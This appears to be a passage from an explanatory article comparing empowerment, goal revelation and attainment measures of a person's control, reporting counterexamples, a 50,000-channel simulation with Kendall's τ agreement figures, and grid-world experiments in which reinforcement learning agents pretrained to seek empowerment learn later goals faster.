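In the second counterexample, which concerns goal revelation, a person pursues one of two goals and an interface delivers it 90% of the time. Otherwise it ends in a failure that is the same for both goals. If the interface swaps the results, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. But the success rate drops from 90% to zero, and the floor drops from 0.531 bits to zero.

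Empowerment doesn't change either, because relabelling a channel's outputs doesn't change its capacity. This is less clearly a fault in empowerment, since the proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could pursue the opposite goal and succeed 90% of the time again, just as someone can learn to use a lamp switch that is wired backwards. The person has the same potential control as before but can't use it until they learn how the relabelled interface works. Empowerment is misleading here if "can bring about" means what the person will manage with their present habits, but accurate if it means what they could do with a correct model.

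Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment guarantees that a person can reach their goals. They don't claim that any of the measures by itself would be a safe objective for an AI system.

### How often the rankings agree

Counterexamples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random channels that give some idea of the frequency. They treated each channel as a state and grouped the states into 1,000 environments of 50. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

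The chain held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In this set-up, the floor ranks states in the same order as the chance of attaining a random goal, so the simulation directly tests the third premise in a noisy world.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when there is no overall agreement. τ averaged 0.58 between empowerment and the floor, so the two put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. It was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, which agreed on about 88% of pairs.

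In 57.8% of environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. A random choice among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, though the researchers compare the result to a coin flip. Near misses were also common, and the state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, in the 98th percentile for empowerment.

Empowerment was therefore a useful but imperfect guide. The test favoured it by including no worthless switches, since every outcome was a possible goal, and no relabelled results. Either could destroy the agreement. But the channels were very noisy, which worked against it. When the researchers made each action's results more concentrated on a few outcomes, agreement between empowerment and goal revelation rose to 0.81, which fits the exact result for deterministic worlds. Larger numbers of actions and outcomes reduced agreement.

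### Agents that learn their goal later

Schneider and colleagues tested the argument on agents that first learned to seek empowerment in a grid world and only later received a goal. For the simpler learning methods, they trained the agents separately on every possible goal cell, in 835 runs per method. The benefit depended on the method:

| Learning method | Effect of learning to seek empowerment first |
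|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which repeats actions that led to reward | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to predict reward | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO, a more elaborate actor-critic method | No clear improvement |
| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Faster learning and a better final result |

The team suspects that agents learn more steadily when they seek empowerment first, and PPO already steadies learning in other ways. REINFORCE agents also benefited in a noisy version of the grid.

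This is close to the ideal case for the argument, because each goal was a single cell and every cell served as the goal in turn. The gains over agents that started from scratch could partly reflect any earlier practice, but a further comparison helps separate that effect from the benefit of seeking high empowerment. Some REINFORCE agents had first learned the action distribution that achieves channel capacity, which spreads them across the reachable cells without seeking those with high empowerment. These agents also learned faster than those without earlier training, but more slowly than those that had learned to move to high-empowerment cells.
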